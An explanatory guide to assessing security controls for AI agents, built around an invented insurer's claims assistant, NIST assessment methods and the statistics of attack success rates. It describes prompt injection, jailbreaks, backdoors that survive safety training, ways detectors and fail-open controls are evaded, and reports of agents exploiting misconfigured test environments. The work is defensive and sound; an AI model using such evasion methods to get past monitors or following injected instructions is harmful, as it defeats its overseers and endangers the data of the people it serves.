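# Reviewing the effectiveness of security controls for AI systems

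## What does a control-effectiveness review examine?

A control-effectiveness review examines whether an organisation's defences against attacks on its AI systems work. Developers, auditors or the organisation's own security staff may carry it out. The practice comes from ordinary information security, where assessors compare access rights, backups and network monitoring with written requirements. AI systems also introduce defences that are themselves trained models, and nobody can confidently predict how such a model will respond to inputs unlike any it has processed before.

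A control, also called a defence, is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. Many of the terms in this field come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One definition in its glossary entry *security control and privacy control* covers policies, procedures and organisational structures as well as technical devices, so a rule that two people must sign off a large payment is a control, just as a firewall is.

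### Effectiveness and risk

NIST publishes a catalogue of controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, and a companion, SP 800-53A, on how to assess them. NIST (2022) updated the companion to match the catalogue's fifth revision. Both documents define control effectiveness as a measure of whether a control contributes to the reduction of security or privacy risk (NIST glossary, *control effectiveness*). Under this definition, even a detector that caught only one attack in ten would count as effective.

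In the assessment step of NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The desired outcome is that the system and the organisation meet their security and privacy requirements. NIST's glossary entry for *security control assessment* includes the same three criteria and refers to the extent to which controls meet each one, which allows assessors to answer in degrees.

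A backup routine can be implemented correctly and operate as intended, yet fail to produce the desired outcome of recovery. For example, backup software may be on the right servers with the right schedule, and run every night without reporting errors. Then a disk fails, and staff discover that they cannot restore anything because the only copy of the decryption key was on that disk. An assessor who had checked only the settings and nightly reports would have missed the fault.

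A reviewer judges risk reduction against inherent risk, which is the risk that an organisation would face if its management took no specific action to change it. NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk* takes this definition from COSO, a joint committee of US accounting and auditing associations. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *residual risk* includes only the responses that an organisation has both documented and performed, so a control that exists only in a policy does not count. The difference between inherent and residual risk is the reduction that the controls have achieved.

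The baseline for an AI system can be hard to define. A company that rents a language model usually gets it with the provider's safety training already applied, and cannot run a version without that training for comparison. A reviewer therefore has to say whether "no controls" means no controls at all or none beyond the provider's.

NIST expects its method to carry over to AI because, according to its *COSAiS Use Cases*, an AI system's security depends closely on the underlying computing infrastructure, where many organisations already have processes for assessing SP 800-53 controls. NIST is now writing overlays, each of which adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one type of system, including language-model assistants and agents (programs in which a model chooses and takes actions). The project's page was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after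 an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The page offers a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, so a reviewer of a language-model assistant still has to adapt the general procedures.

### The attacks

Prompt injection is the most important attack on systems that read text from outside. The attacker places instructions in content that the AI system reads, so that it acts for the attacker. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, that this works because generative models take in data and instructions through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user and types instructions that override those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the instructions in a web page,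 document or email that the system later reads, and the user is often the victim.

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards forbid, such as answering a question it would normally refuse. Evasion is an older, related attack in which the attacker alters an input so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category. For example, small changes to a stop sign can lead a vision system to read it as a speed limit sign. Attackers may also be able to use evasion against defences, because a detector of malicious text is a classifier and the text could be worded so that the detector labels it harmless.

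Other attacks begin before the system is in use or target the model itself. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and so shapes the model's later behaviour, perhaps only when a trigger phrase appears. In model extraction, the attacker uses carefully chosen queries to learn a model's architecture or parameters. A supply-chain compromise enters through something the organisation obtained from others, such as a software library, a dataset or a pre-trained model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which malicious behaviour planted in a pre-trained model survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

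### An invented example: the claims assistant

This example uses an invented insurer and system. The insurer runs a claims assistant, an agent built on a language model rented from a provider. A claims handler gives the assistant a task, such as answering a garage's question about a repair. The assistant reads incoming email, opens web pages, queries customer records, sends email and prepares payments. Anyone can email the claims address and so put text in front of the model. An attacker might try to get another customer's record sent to an outside address, or to get a false claim paid.

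The insurer has six controls.

| Control | What it does | What its decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt instruction | Directs the model, in the standing text that precedes every task, to treat emails and web pages as information and never as orders | The assistant's own model |
| Hardened model | Resists injected instructions as a result of the provider's training | The assistant's own model |
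| Input detector | Scores each email and web page, and holds back those above a threshold | A separate trained classifier |
| Tool-call checker | Compares each action that the assistant proposes with the handler's task, and blocks those that do not fit | A second language model |
| Human approval | Holds every payment until a claims handler releases it | A person; ordinary code enforces the hold |
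| Logging | Records inputs, actions and the other controls' verdicts | Ordinary code |

The first four controls are model-based, meaning their decisions come from a trained model. The payment hold and the log are rule-based, because ordinary code enforces them regardless of any model's output. Human approval applies only to payments, so the assistant can send an email without anyone looking at it.

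### How an assessor collects evidence

SP 800-53A gives the assessor three methods: examine, interview and test. Examining means reviewing, inspecting or analysing something, and interviewing means holding discussions with individuals or groups. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) derives its procedures from SP 800-53A and shows how to combine the methods. Each procedure starts with statements, and the assessor must determine whether each is true. For administrator accounts, one statement is that the system restricts these accounts to named people or roles. The assessor examines the policy, the account list and the settings, interviews the administrators, and tests the mechanism that enforces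 the restriction. The finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the latter also covers cases in which the assessor could not get enough information to decide.

To examine the insurer's input detector, reviewers read its design and check its version, its threshold and the points at which text enters. They interview the engineer who sets the threshold and whoever handles the messages the detector holds back. To test the detector, they send emails with known injections through it and record how it classifies them.

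Assessors choose separately how thorough the review should be. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for an older revision of the catalogue, grades both depth and coverage as basic, focused or comprehensive. For documents, depth ranges from a high-level review for obvious errors and omissions to a thorough analysis. Coverage ranges from a representative sample to a larger one that includes the items most important to the assessment. These grades describe the assessor's diligence, and an assessor could test a detector on a very large sample of known attacks and still learn little about how it would perform against an opponent who writes a new one.

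### Working as intended and still failing

Suppose the assessor finds the detector on both routes by which outside text reaches the assistant, in the right version and with the right threshold. When the insurer runs several hundred known injection emails through it, the detector flags nearly all of them, and it lets ordinary claims mail pass, as its maker promised. An attacker then emails the claims address, fails, and tries again with different wording. A more patient attacker buys the same detector and tests messages against it in private. Eventually one version scores below the threshold, the other controls let the resulting action through, and the assistant emails a customer's record to a stranger. This happens without any malfunction, since the detector scored the message as its training led it to.

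Rule-based controls are less prone to this. If code allowed the assistant to send mail only to addresses already in the claim file, an assessor could read the rule, try some addresses inside and outside the file, and reasonably expect the code to treat other addresses the same way. The code might still contain a bug, or the rule might be a poor one (an attacker may manage to get an address into the file). A trained detector has no such rule for the assessor to read. It generalises from examples, so its behaviour on the tested messages is weak evidence about how it will handle messages written to defeat it.

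The insurer's file contains static attacks, which were fixed before testing of the defence began. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or revises based on the defence and its responses. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they are useful for checking whether an update has damaged a control that used to work. They mostly show whether a control operates as intended. Their pass rate covers only the attacks in the file, and it may overstate the control's effectiveness further if the maker trained the control on the same public collection.

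Vassilev and colleagues hold that a mitigation's effectiveness depends on how it withstands unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, so researchers who propose a mitigation should also try to break it. They add that evaluations lose rigour because this is difficult and slow, and that new mitigations often look very powerful before somebody quickly shows that they are not robust to other types of attack. Tests of language models may also understate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve. They warn that detectors are themselves open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. This last risk matters for the insurer because four of its six controls rely on a model's judgement.

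For a model-based control, the third part of effectiveness needs an attack budget, meaning the queries, time, money or expert hours that the attacker may use. This is because an attacker with unlimited attempts may defeat almost anything. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that gives this some support: as long as a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. On that result, a review that required every attack to fail would be pointless, because a model with even a small chance of misbehaving could not meet the requirement. They also say that testing can close off many routes and raise the difficulty of an attack above the effort or skill of those who would attempt it. A reviewer can check a finding such as "Two specialists with a week and a thousand messages did not get past the detector", but not "The detector stops injected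 emails".

### Four questions

A control-effectiveness review examines which controls are deployed, which attacks get past them, which attacks no control stops, and what limits the harm. The order matters because each answer is needed to work out the next.

An inventory of the deployed controls covers the first part of effectiveness and gives the testers their targets. At the insurer, it might show that the detector scores the body of an email but skips the attachments, which would be useful to know before spending a week on wording to evade the detector. The testers then attack the deployed controls and report a residual bypass rate, which is the share of test cases in which an adaptive attacker with a stated budget gets past a control that is in place.

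Reviewers then compare those results with a list of attack techniques to find the gaps. A technique is unmitigated if nobody has shown that any deployed control works against it, either because testers defeated the control or because there was no control to test. For example, the insurer could not use any of its six controls to detect a backdoor planted in the provider's model before delivery, although the log might help to reconstruct the damage.

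The reviewer looks for compensating controls, which limit the harm when an attack gets past the primary control (the one the system mainly relies on against that attack). At the insurer, a claims handler still has to approve each payment and may catch a false one if he reads the claim first. There is less protection against customer records being stolen by email, because the only control there that doesn't depend on a model is a log that somebody may read the following week. Most of the assistant's residual risk therefore comes from outgoing email, and the insurer has to decide whether to accept that risk, add a control on outgoing email, or remove the assistant's permission to send it.

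## Which defences are deployed?

The controls that act on an organisation's live traffic may differ from the approved controls listed in its security documents, and testers need to know which ones they are attacking. A reviewer can build an inventory by finding the AI systems, tracing the paths by which outside text could lead to an action, and then recording which paths each control acts on.

### Finding the systems

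The reviewer starts from the list of approved systems and looks for any that are missing from it. Expense claims show subscriptions that staff bought for themselves, network logs show which machines contact model providers, and a search of the organisation's code may turn up access keys. Suppliers may also have switched on AI features in software the organisation already uses, without anyone there deciding to adopt them.

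Security staff call these unapproved tools shadow AI. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, IBM found in 2025 that organisations with a lot of ungoverned shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. Those organisations may have been careless in other ways, so the figure does not show that shadow AI caused the extra cost. The more direct reason to look for unapproved systems is that the approved system's controls do not protect them. Suppose a claims handler at the insurer has written a script that sends garages' letters to the rented model for summarising. The script has its own access key, and its traffic never passes through the approved system's detector or log. The insurer finds the script through its network logs and shuts it down.

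An organisation with dozens of systems has to decide which to trace first. Help Net Security summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. They argue that risk concentrates where a single agent has access to sensitive data, can communicate externally and takes in untrusted content. The claims assistant does all three, so it belongs near the top of the insurer's list.

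### Tracing the paths

A path starts at an entry, a place where an outsider can write, and runs through the model to an action with effects outside the system. The reviewer lists the entries and actions separately, then checks whether text from each entry could influence each action. In most agents, text from every entry could influence every action, because everything the model reads goes into one context, the text from which it produces its next output.

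The insurer's engineers would probably name two entry points, emails and web pages, but tracing the assistant's inputs reveals two more. One is the estimates that garages send as attachments, which the assistant converts to text and reads separately from the email body. The other is a field in customer records where customers describe their accident through a web form, so an outsider may have written part of a document that looks internal.

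The assistant can take three outward actions, which are sending an email, preparing a payment and opening a web page. Opening a page counts because the request can carry data to whoever runs the site. Looking up a customer record does not count, although an attacker who wanted the data would need the assistant to do this first. Pairing each of the four entries with each of the three actions gives twelve paths.

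### One record for each control

The reviewer then writes a record for each control. The table shows the fields, with the insurer's input detector as the example.

| Field | What the reviewer enters | Input detector |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The person who can change the control and answers for it | Head of security engineering |
| Location | The point on the path where the control acts | After the mail server and after the web tool, before the model |
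| Attack addressed | A named technique, preferably from a published taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection |
| Model and version | For a rule-based control, the software version | Version 2.3, threshold 0.8 |
| Blocking or only logging | What the control does when it finds something | Blocks |
| Share of traffic covered | Measured on live traffic | 65% |
| Behaviour on failure | What happens if the control crashes or is too slow | Lets the message through unscored after two seconds |
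| Last test | Date, version and kind of attack | Eight months ago, version 2.1, static attacks |
| Evidence | What the reviewer saw, and where | Settings page; results of a probe |

The share of traffic covered is the number of items of outside text that the control examined, divided by the number that reached the model. In one week the assistant read 10,000 such items. The detector scored only the 5,000 email bodies and 1,500 web pages among them, so it covered 65%. This figure is useful for finding gaps, but it is a poor measure of protection, because an attacker who knows that attachments are not scored, or finds out by trial, can put the instructions in an attachment every time.

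How a control behaves when it fails needs its own field because engineers often choose this behaviour for convenience. A control that fails open lets traffic through when it stops working, while one that fails closed blocks it. The insurer's detector fails open so that a slow server does not hold up claims. An attacker might therefore get past the detector without fooling it, by slowing it down, perhaps with a flood of long emails.

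The last test in the example covers a version the insurer no longer runs. Retraining can change a detector's scores on any message, so the old result is weak evidence about version 2.3.

### Documented, configured and enforced

A documented control appears in a policy or design, a configured control also appears in the running system's settings, and an enforced control acts on live traffic. An assessor can check whether a control is documented and configured by reading, but has to test whether it is enforced.

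The simplest test is a harmless probe, a message or action that should trigger the control but would do no damage if it got through. To probe the detector, the reviewer emails the claims address from an outside account. The message includes a unique reference number and a crude injected instruction, taken from the detector maker's samples, that asks only for a meaningless code word in the reply. The reviewer writes down the expected result before sending the message, then searches for the reference number in the detector's records, in the text that reached the model and in the log.

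If the detector blocked the message, it is enforced on that path. If it flagged the message but the model still received it, the detector only logs. If the detector has no record of the message, the message bypassed it. This happens at the insurer when the reviewer repeats the probe with the same text in an attachment. The probe should be crude, because if a subtle one got through, the reviewer would not know whether the detector was off or had misclassified the text.

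A control may not run the way its settings page shows. Under the insurer's policy, the tool-call checker should block actions that do not fit the handler's task, and the settings page reads "block". To test this, an engineer submits a proposed email that is addressed to the reviewer and unrelated to the task, and the email arrives. The checker had correctly classified the email as unrelated, but a start-up script left over from a trial had set it to log such actions without blocking them. After the engineers remove the script, the reviewer repeats the test and the checker blocks the email.

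A correctly configured control can still fail because of its design. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot monitor what happens once the call starts a separate program. An application's list of permitted commands may therefore not restrict a second program that a permitted command starts. Controls in the operating system cover every program in the restricted environment, however it started.

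In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some test environments assumed to be isolated were not. In October, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to design controls accordingly. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also want operators to check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but the same check makes sense for deployers after any change of version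 or settings.

A successful probe establishes only that the control was running on one path on one day.

### How the model-based controls work

For a model-based control, the reviewer also needs to know what the control assumes, because an attacker will try to make that assumption false. Researchers have proposed many of these defences. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 41 papers on defences against prompt injection, from a search that ended in October 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) group the defences they studied into four families, and they bypassed examples of each.

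With **prompt wording** defences, the developer changes the text around the untrusted content but not the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) describes spotlighting, in which the developer marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions. In the simplest version, the developer puts a symbol before and after the document and uses the system prompt to instruct the model never to obey anything between the two. A stronger version, datamarking, repeats a special marker throughout the document. In sandwiching, the developer repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last.

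These methods are meant to make a model give more weight to a clearly marked task than to instructions inside the content, but they may work for a different reason. Researchers who tried spotlighting on Google's Gemini models inserted a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body of each email. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the defence worked mainly because the markers broke up the tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes) in the attacker's trigger phrases. The researchers therefore expected it to do poorly against attacks in some other languages, which a reviewer who knew only the intended mechanism would have had no reason to test.

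A hardened prompt also gives no signal when an injection gets past it, as *BASIS* (2026) points out, so its record can never include a count of blocked attacks.

In **adversarial fine-tuning**, the developer continues the model's training on examples of attacks. For prompt injection, the training data mix clean prompts with prompts that contain injections, and the model learns to carry out the user's task in both. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are published examples. According to *LongPIBench* (2026), the smaller Meta SecAlign model is widely regarded as the state of the art on existing benchmarks. Circuit Breakers applies a similar idea to jailbreaks.

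Developers who train a model on varied attacks assume that it will also resist attacks outside the training set. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks did not carry over to new ones. Robustness improved only when developers searched for new attacks against the current model during training, and then only for the kinds of attack included in the search. Reviewers can therefore usefully ask a provider whether it trained on a fixed collection of attacks or generated new ones as the model changed.

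**Input and output detectors.** A detector examines text before it reaches the main model, or examines the main model's output before anything acts on it. Rule-based detectors search for known phrases. They are fast and seldom flag innocent text, but an attacker can get past them by paraphrasing, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes. Other detectors are small classifiers, typically language models fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in two versions, with 22 million and 86 million parameters. A detector can also be a second large model, as in the insurer's tool-call checker.

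Detectors rely on recognisable differences between malicious and ordinary text, but an injected instruction can read like a routine office notice. A threshold low enough to catch it would also hold back many real notices. *AgentWatcher* (2026) reports that existing detectors become much less effective as the text grows longer, so a detector that works on emails may do worse on a forty-page repair file. According to *BASIS*, most detectors also do not estimate whether the main model would have followed the instruction. Some of the messages they hold back would therefore have done no harm.

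In a hidden-canary check, the defender gives a model a secret task and tests whether untrusted text disrupts it. In DataSentinel, the defender asks a separate model to repeat a secret key once while ignoring the text that follows. The text passes if the model returns the key. Otherwise, the text has presumably diverted the model, and the defender treats it as an injection. DataSentinel fine-tunes this model against attacks designed to evade detection.

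MELON applies a similar test to an agent's actions. The agent runs once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral request to summarise what the tools returned. MELON raises an alarm if any tool call appears in both runs, because a call that the agent makes without the user's request probably came from the returned content. The extra run adds computation and delay.

Both methods assume that the attacker does not know the secret task, or at least cannot write text that has a different effect under it. If an injected instruction takes effect only in the normal run, *A* and *B* have nothing in common and MELON does not flag the attack. The inventory should therefore record who can read the secret prompt and whether the deployer uses the published default.

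### Provider and deployer

The model's provider and the insurer each manage some of the claims assistant's controls. The provider trains the model and decides which version it serves. The insurer writes the system prompt, chooses the tools, runs the detector and the checker, and employs the people who approve payments. The provider normally does any adversarial fine-tuning because, according to *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), this requires access to the model's weights (its learned parameters) and a lot of computing power. Either organisation can add a detector or change the prompt.

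Safeguards trained into the weights are present wherever the provider serves those weights, but safeguards that run beside the model are present only where somebody has connected them. A provider might screen every message in its own chat application but not messages sent through customers' own software, or it might offer screening as an option that those customers have to switch on. The same model may also be available through a cloud company with different filters, or as a download with no filters.

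A deployer can therefore rely on a safeguard that it does not have. The insurer's first list had seven controls, including the provider's injection filter, which an engineer had found in the provider's safety report. The report described the chat application, but the insurer rents the model through a cloud company. When the reviewer asked the cloud company in writing, it replied that no such filter ran on its service, and the insurer removed the entry.

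If the provider tested the model with its filter running, the insurer cannot apply the published results to the model alone. The reviewer should ask the provider which model version and access route its tests covered, which safeguards were active, and whether it gives notice before changing any of them. The reviewer can then send harmless probes through the insurer's own access route. These may reveal a filter, but the reviewer cannot easily tell a filter's refusal from the model's own.

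### Controls that nobody installed

The reviewer needs to compare the inventory of existing controls with an outside list, because the inventory leaves out any controls that nobody thought of.

NIST is developing overlays of security controls for AI systems in a project called COSIS (formerly COSAiS). It proposes overlays for five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and security controls for AI developers. The overlays are voluntary, and organisations may use all or part of them.

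NIST published the project's concept paper in August 2025 and its annotated outline for predictive AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), the following January. According to the outline, the series will have a general volume on method and four volumes of controls, one of which will cover both single agents and multi-agent systems. NIST intended to release public drafts of the general and predictive AI volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027. In late October, the project page listed neither draft. The volumes on generative AI and agents, the two that would suit the claims assistant, come later in the series.

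The outline assumes that the organisation has already implemented NIST's moderate baseline, the starting set of SP 800-53 controls for systems whose failure could do serious, but not severe or catastrophic, harm. The overlay covers only the controls that need attention because of AI, so an organisation could implement every control in it and still lack ordinary protections from the baseline. A private insurer may never have adopted the baseline, so its reviewer would have to check those protections separately. NIST has invited objections to this assumption and says it may revise it.

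The outline's format is already useful because each entry shows whether the control is in the moderate baseline, which phase of the model's life it applies to, what it assumes, and which attack it addresses. The attacks are labelled with identifiers from the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft examples include least privilege (giving each user and program only the access it needs), preventing data from leaving the network, and filtering a system's output. In November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of a new edition for comment, with a separate index of attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). A reviewer who uses the identifiers should note which edition they come from.

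Another list comes from the experience of attackers. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the company's red team reports on six months of assessing agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. When an agent proved exploitable, the team typically found the same failings:

- **No access control on the agent.** Several agents held individual users' credentials, yet any authorised user of the internal network could talk to them.
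- **Tools that run arbitrary code.** Anyone who could influence the model's output could then run commands. Second models set to review the commands tended to approve routine ones, such as installing a software package, even when the package was malicious.
- **No limits on outgoing connections.** Where strict limits existed, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which made them slower and less reliable.
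- **Passwords and keys in plain text.** Testers could sometimes talk an agent into revealing these in the chat, even when the network limits held.

The mitigation the team saw most often was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. NVIDIA says that such defences close none of the four gaps and recommends restrictions enforced outside the model. Its recommendations include its own sandbox product. NVIDIA does not say how many agents the team assessed or how many had each fault, so readers cannot tell from the list how common the faults are elsewhere. Reviewers can still use the list as a set of questions, since each fault is easy to check for.

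At the insurer, only claims handlers can log in to the assistant, and it has no tool for running code. The program that sends email holds the mail password where the model can't access it. The assistant has the third fault because it can open any web address and send email to anyone.

### The claims assistant's inventory

The reviewer can now fill in the insurer's list. The table omits fields that matter less for comparing the controls. The paths column shows how many of the twelve paths each control covers.

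| Control | Owner | Paths | Effect | On failure | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt instruction | Assistant team | 12 | Influences the model | Silent | Configured: the text appears in the live prompt |
| Hardened model | Provider | 12 | Influences the model | Silent | Documented: the provider describes the training, and the service confirms the version |
| Input detector | Security engineering | 6 | Blocks | Open | Enforced on email bodies and web pages; absent from attachments and records |
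| Tool-call checker | Assistant team | 12 | Blocks | Closed | Enforced, after engineers removed the start-up script |
| Human approval | Claims manager | 4 | Blocks | Closed | Enforced: a one-pound test payment waited for release |
| Logging | Security operations | 12 | Records | The assistant carries on without a log | Enforced: the probes' reference numbers appear |

For the first two controls, a reviewer can use a probe to confirm little more than that the instruction reaches the model and that the right model replies. The reviewer needs adversarial testing to find out whether the model resists an injection.

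The detector covers six paths and human approval covers four. The two paths from an email body or a web page to a payment have both, so eight paths have at least one. The remaining four lead from an attachment or a customer record to an outgoing email or a web request. On these, only three model-based controls protect a customer's data from an attacker: the system prompt, the provider's training and the tool-call checker. The testers should start with these four paths, using an attachment that looks like a garage's estimate.

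## How is the residual bypass rate calculated?

The residual bypass rate is the fraction of test cases, or scenarios, in which an adaptive attacker got past the control within the stated budget. Each scenario consists of a user's task, a place where the attacker can write, and the attacker's goal. Two teams can report very different rates for the same test if they count the results differently.

At the insurer, the testers measure the input detector only on the two routes where it runs. They write 80 scenarios, 40 starting from an email body and 40 from a web page. To measure the detector alone, they switch off the other controls in a copy of the assistant and replace its hardened model with one that readily follows injected instructions. An attack succeeds if the detector lets the text through and the replacement model then does what the attacker wanted.

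The testers first try static attacks, sending 100 known injections in each scenario. They then give the same scenarios to specialists, who may also send 100 messages in each but can revise every message after seeing how the detector treated the last one. The static attacks succeed in 1 of the 80 scenarios and the adaptive attacks in 24, or 30%. Because both kinds of attack had the same number of attempts, the difference comes from the adaptation.

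### Attempts, scenarios and budgets

Testers can express the result of such a test in several ways:

- Success per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts
- Success per scenario = scenarios with at least one successful attempt ÷ all scenarios
- Success within k attempts = scenarios with at least one success in the first k attempts ÷ all scenarios
- Attack resistance after k attempts = 1 − success within k attempts

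When k is the whole attempt budget, success within k attempts equals success per scenario. For an adaptive attacker, this is the residual bypass rate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports attack resistance instead, so a high figure is good for the defender.

The insurer's specialists sent 6,560 messages, stopping work on each scenario once they succeeded. Their 24 successes are 0.4% of those messages. The table shows how the number of scenarios in which they succeeded grew with the number of attempts allowed.

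| Attempts allowed (k) | Scenarios with a success | Success within k | Resistance after k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 17 | 21% | 79% |
| 100 | 24 | 30% | 70% |

The detector's maker could truthfully advertise that the detector stopped 99.6% of the specialists' messages, even though the specialists got past it in 30% of scenarios. The rate per scenario is more useful to the insurer, because an attacker whose first 89 messages are stopped can still get a customer's record with the ninetieth.

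Published results mix these units, sometimes within one paper. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for secrets stored in a system prompt, using an automated attacker that sent ten attacks per round. The paper's main comparison defines the leak rate as the share of rounds with a leak, but a later comparison defines it as the share of attacks that caused one. In the later comparison, one combination of defences leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, or 0.5%. If each leak occurred in a different round, the rate per round would be 23 of 500, or 4.6%. The attacker ran only one campaign, which succeeded, so the rate per campaign would be 100%.

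Other publishers give both rates. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.8 model in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each, and reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one succeeded. The article's title gives 31.5% without specifying whether it is a share of attempts or of environments.

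Comparisons between attacks can also go wrong when one attack gets more tries than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The newer method had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, while the older one had a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent a set of harmful requests from another study to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, while the best jailbreak in that study had scored 88% with a similar number of tries.

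### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance of success p, and the attempts are independent, then:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the attack instead always works in 1% of scenarios and never works in the others, the average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but the attacker succeeds in only 1% of scenarios, even after 100 attempts at each. A reviewer who knows only the average per attempt therefore cannot work out the rate per scenario.

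If each scenario i has its own chance p_i of success per attempt, the chance of success within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over the scenarios. Published figures suggest that real systems lie between the two extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. For OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where the same assumption would give 38%. Some scenarios are evidently much harder than others, and repeating the same attempts does little against the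 hardest.

A reviewer who cannot afford a thousand attempts per scenario may want to predict the result from a hundred. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances p_i follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the number of successes in each scenario, which gives a parameter α, and extrapolate from n attempts to a larger number N:

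success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α

A larger α means the remaining scenarios fall faster as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three jailbreak methods and two models. They used 100 attempts to predict success within 1,000, and their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an error of 12 points, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a chance of exactly zero. They also found that one attack can be weaker than another on the first attempt and stronger by the fifteenth, so a ranking of attacks or defences also needs a stated k.

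Their fitted values describe one set of requests, one attacker, one model and one way of judging success, and they warn against treating the values as universal. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, but an adaptive attacker learns from failures. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with its external defences switched off, in 100 scenarios. Their attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with its full budget of 320. If the chance of a query succeeding in a given scenario had stayed fixed, successes would have grown no faster than the number of queries, to an expected total of at most about 28. With 100 scenarios the excess may be luck, but we would also expect it from an attacker that improves as it goes. For adaptive attacks, a reviewer should therefore report success at budgets the testers actually used.

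### How precise is a result from 80 scenarios?

Another 80 scenarios of the same kind would probably not give exactly 24 successes. A confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. The usual formula for a proportion p from n trials is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly for small samples and rare events. For the insurer's static result, 1 in 80, it gives an interval from −1.2% to 3.7%, which includes impossible negative rates. At zero successes the interval has no width, wrongly implying certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that 95% intervals from this formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

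They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for pass-or-fail tests. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the adaptive result, p is 0.30 and n is 80, so the interval runs from about 21% to 41%. For the static result, it runs from 0.2% to 6.7%. The two intervals are so far apart that chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The insurer would need about 320 scenarios to halve the width of the adaptive interval.

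The number n should count independent scenarios. If the testers had written 20 scenarios and reworded each one three times to reach 80, an attack that worked on one wording would often work on the others. If all four versions always gave the same result, the test would contain only 20 independent results, and the interval would run from about 15% to 52%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with groups of related questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right size.

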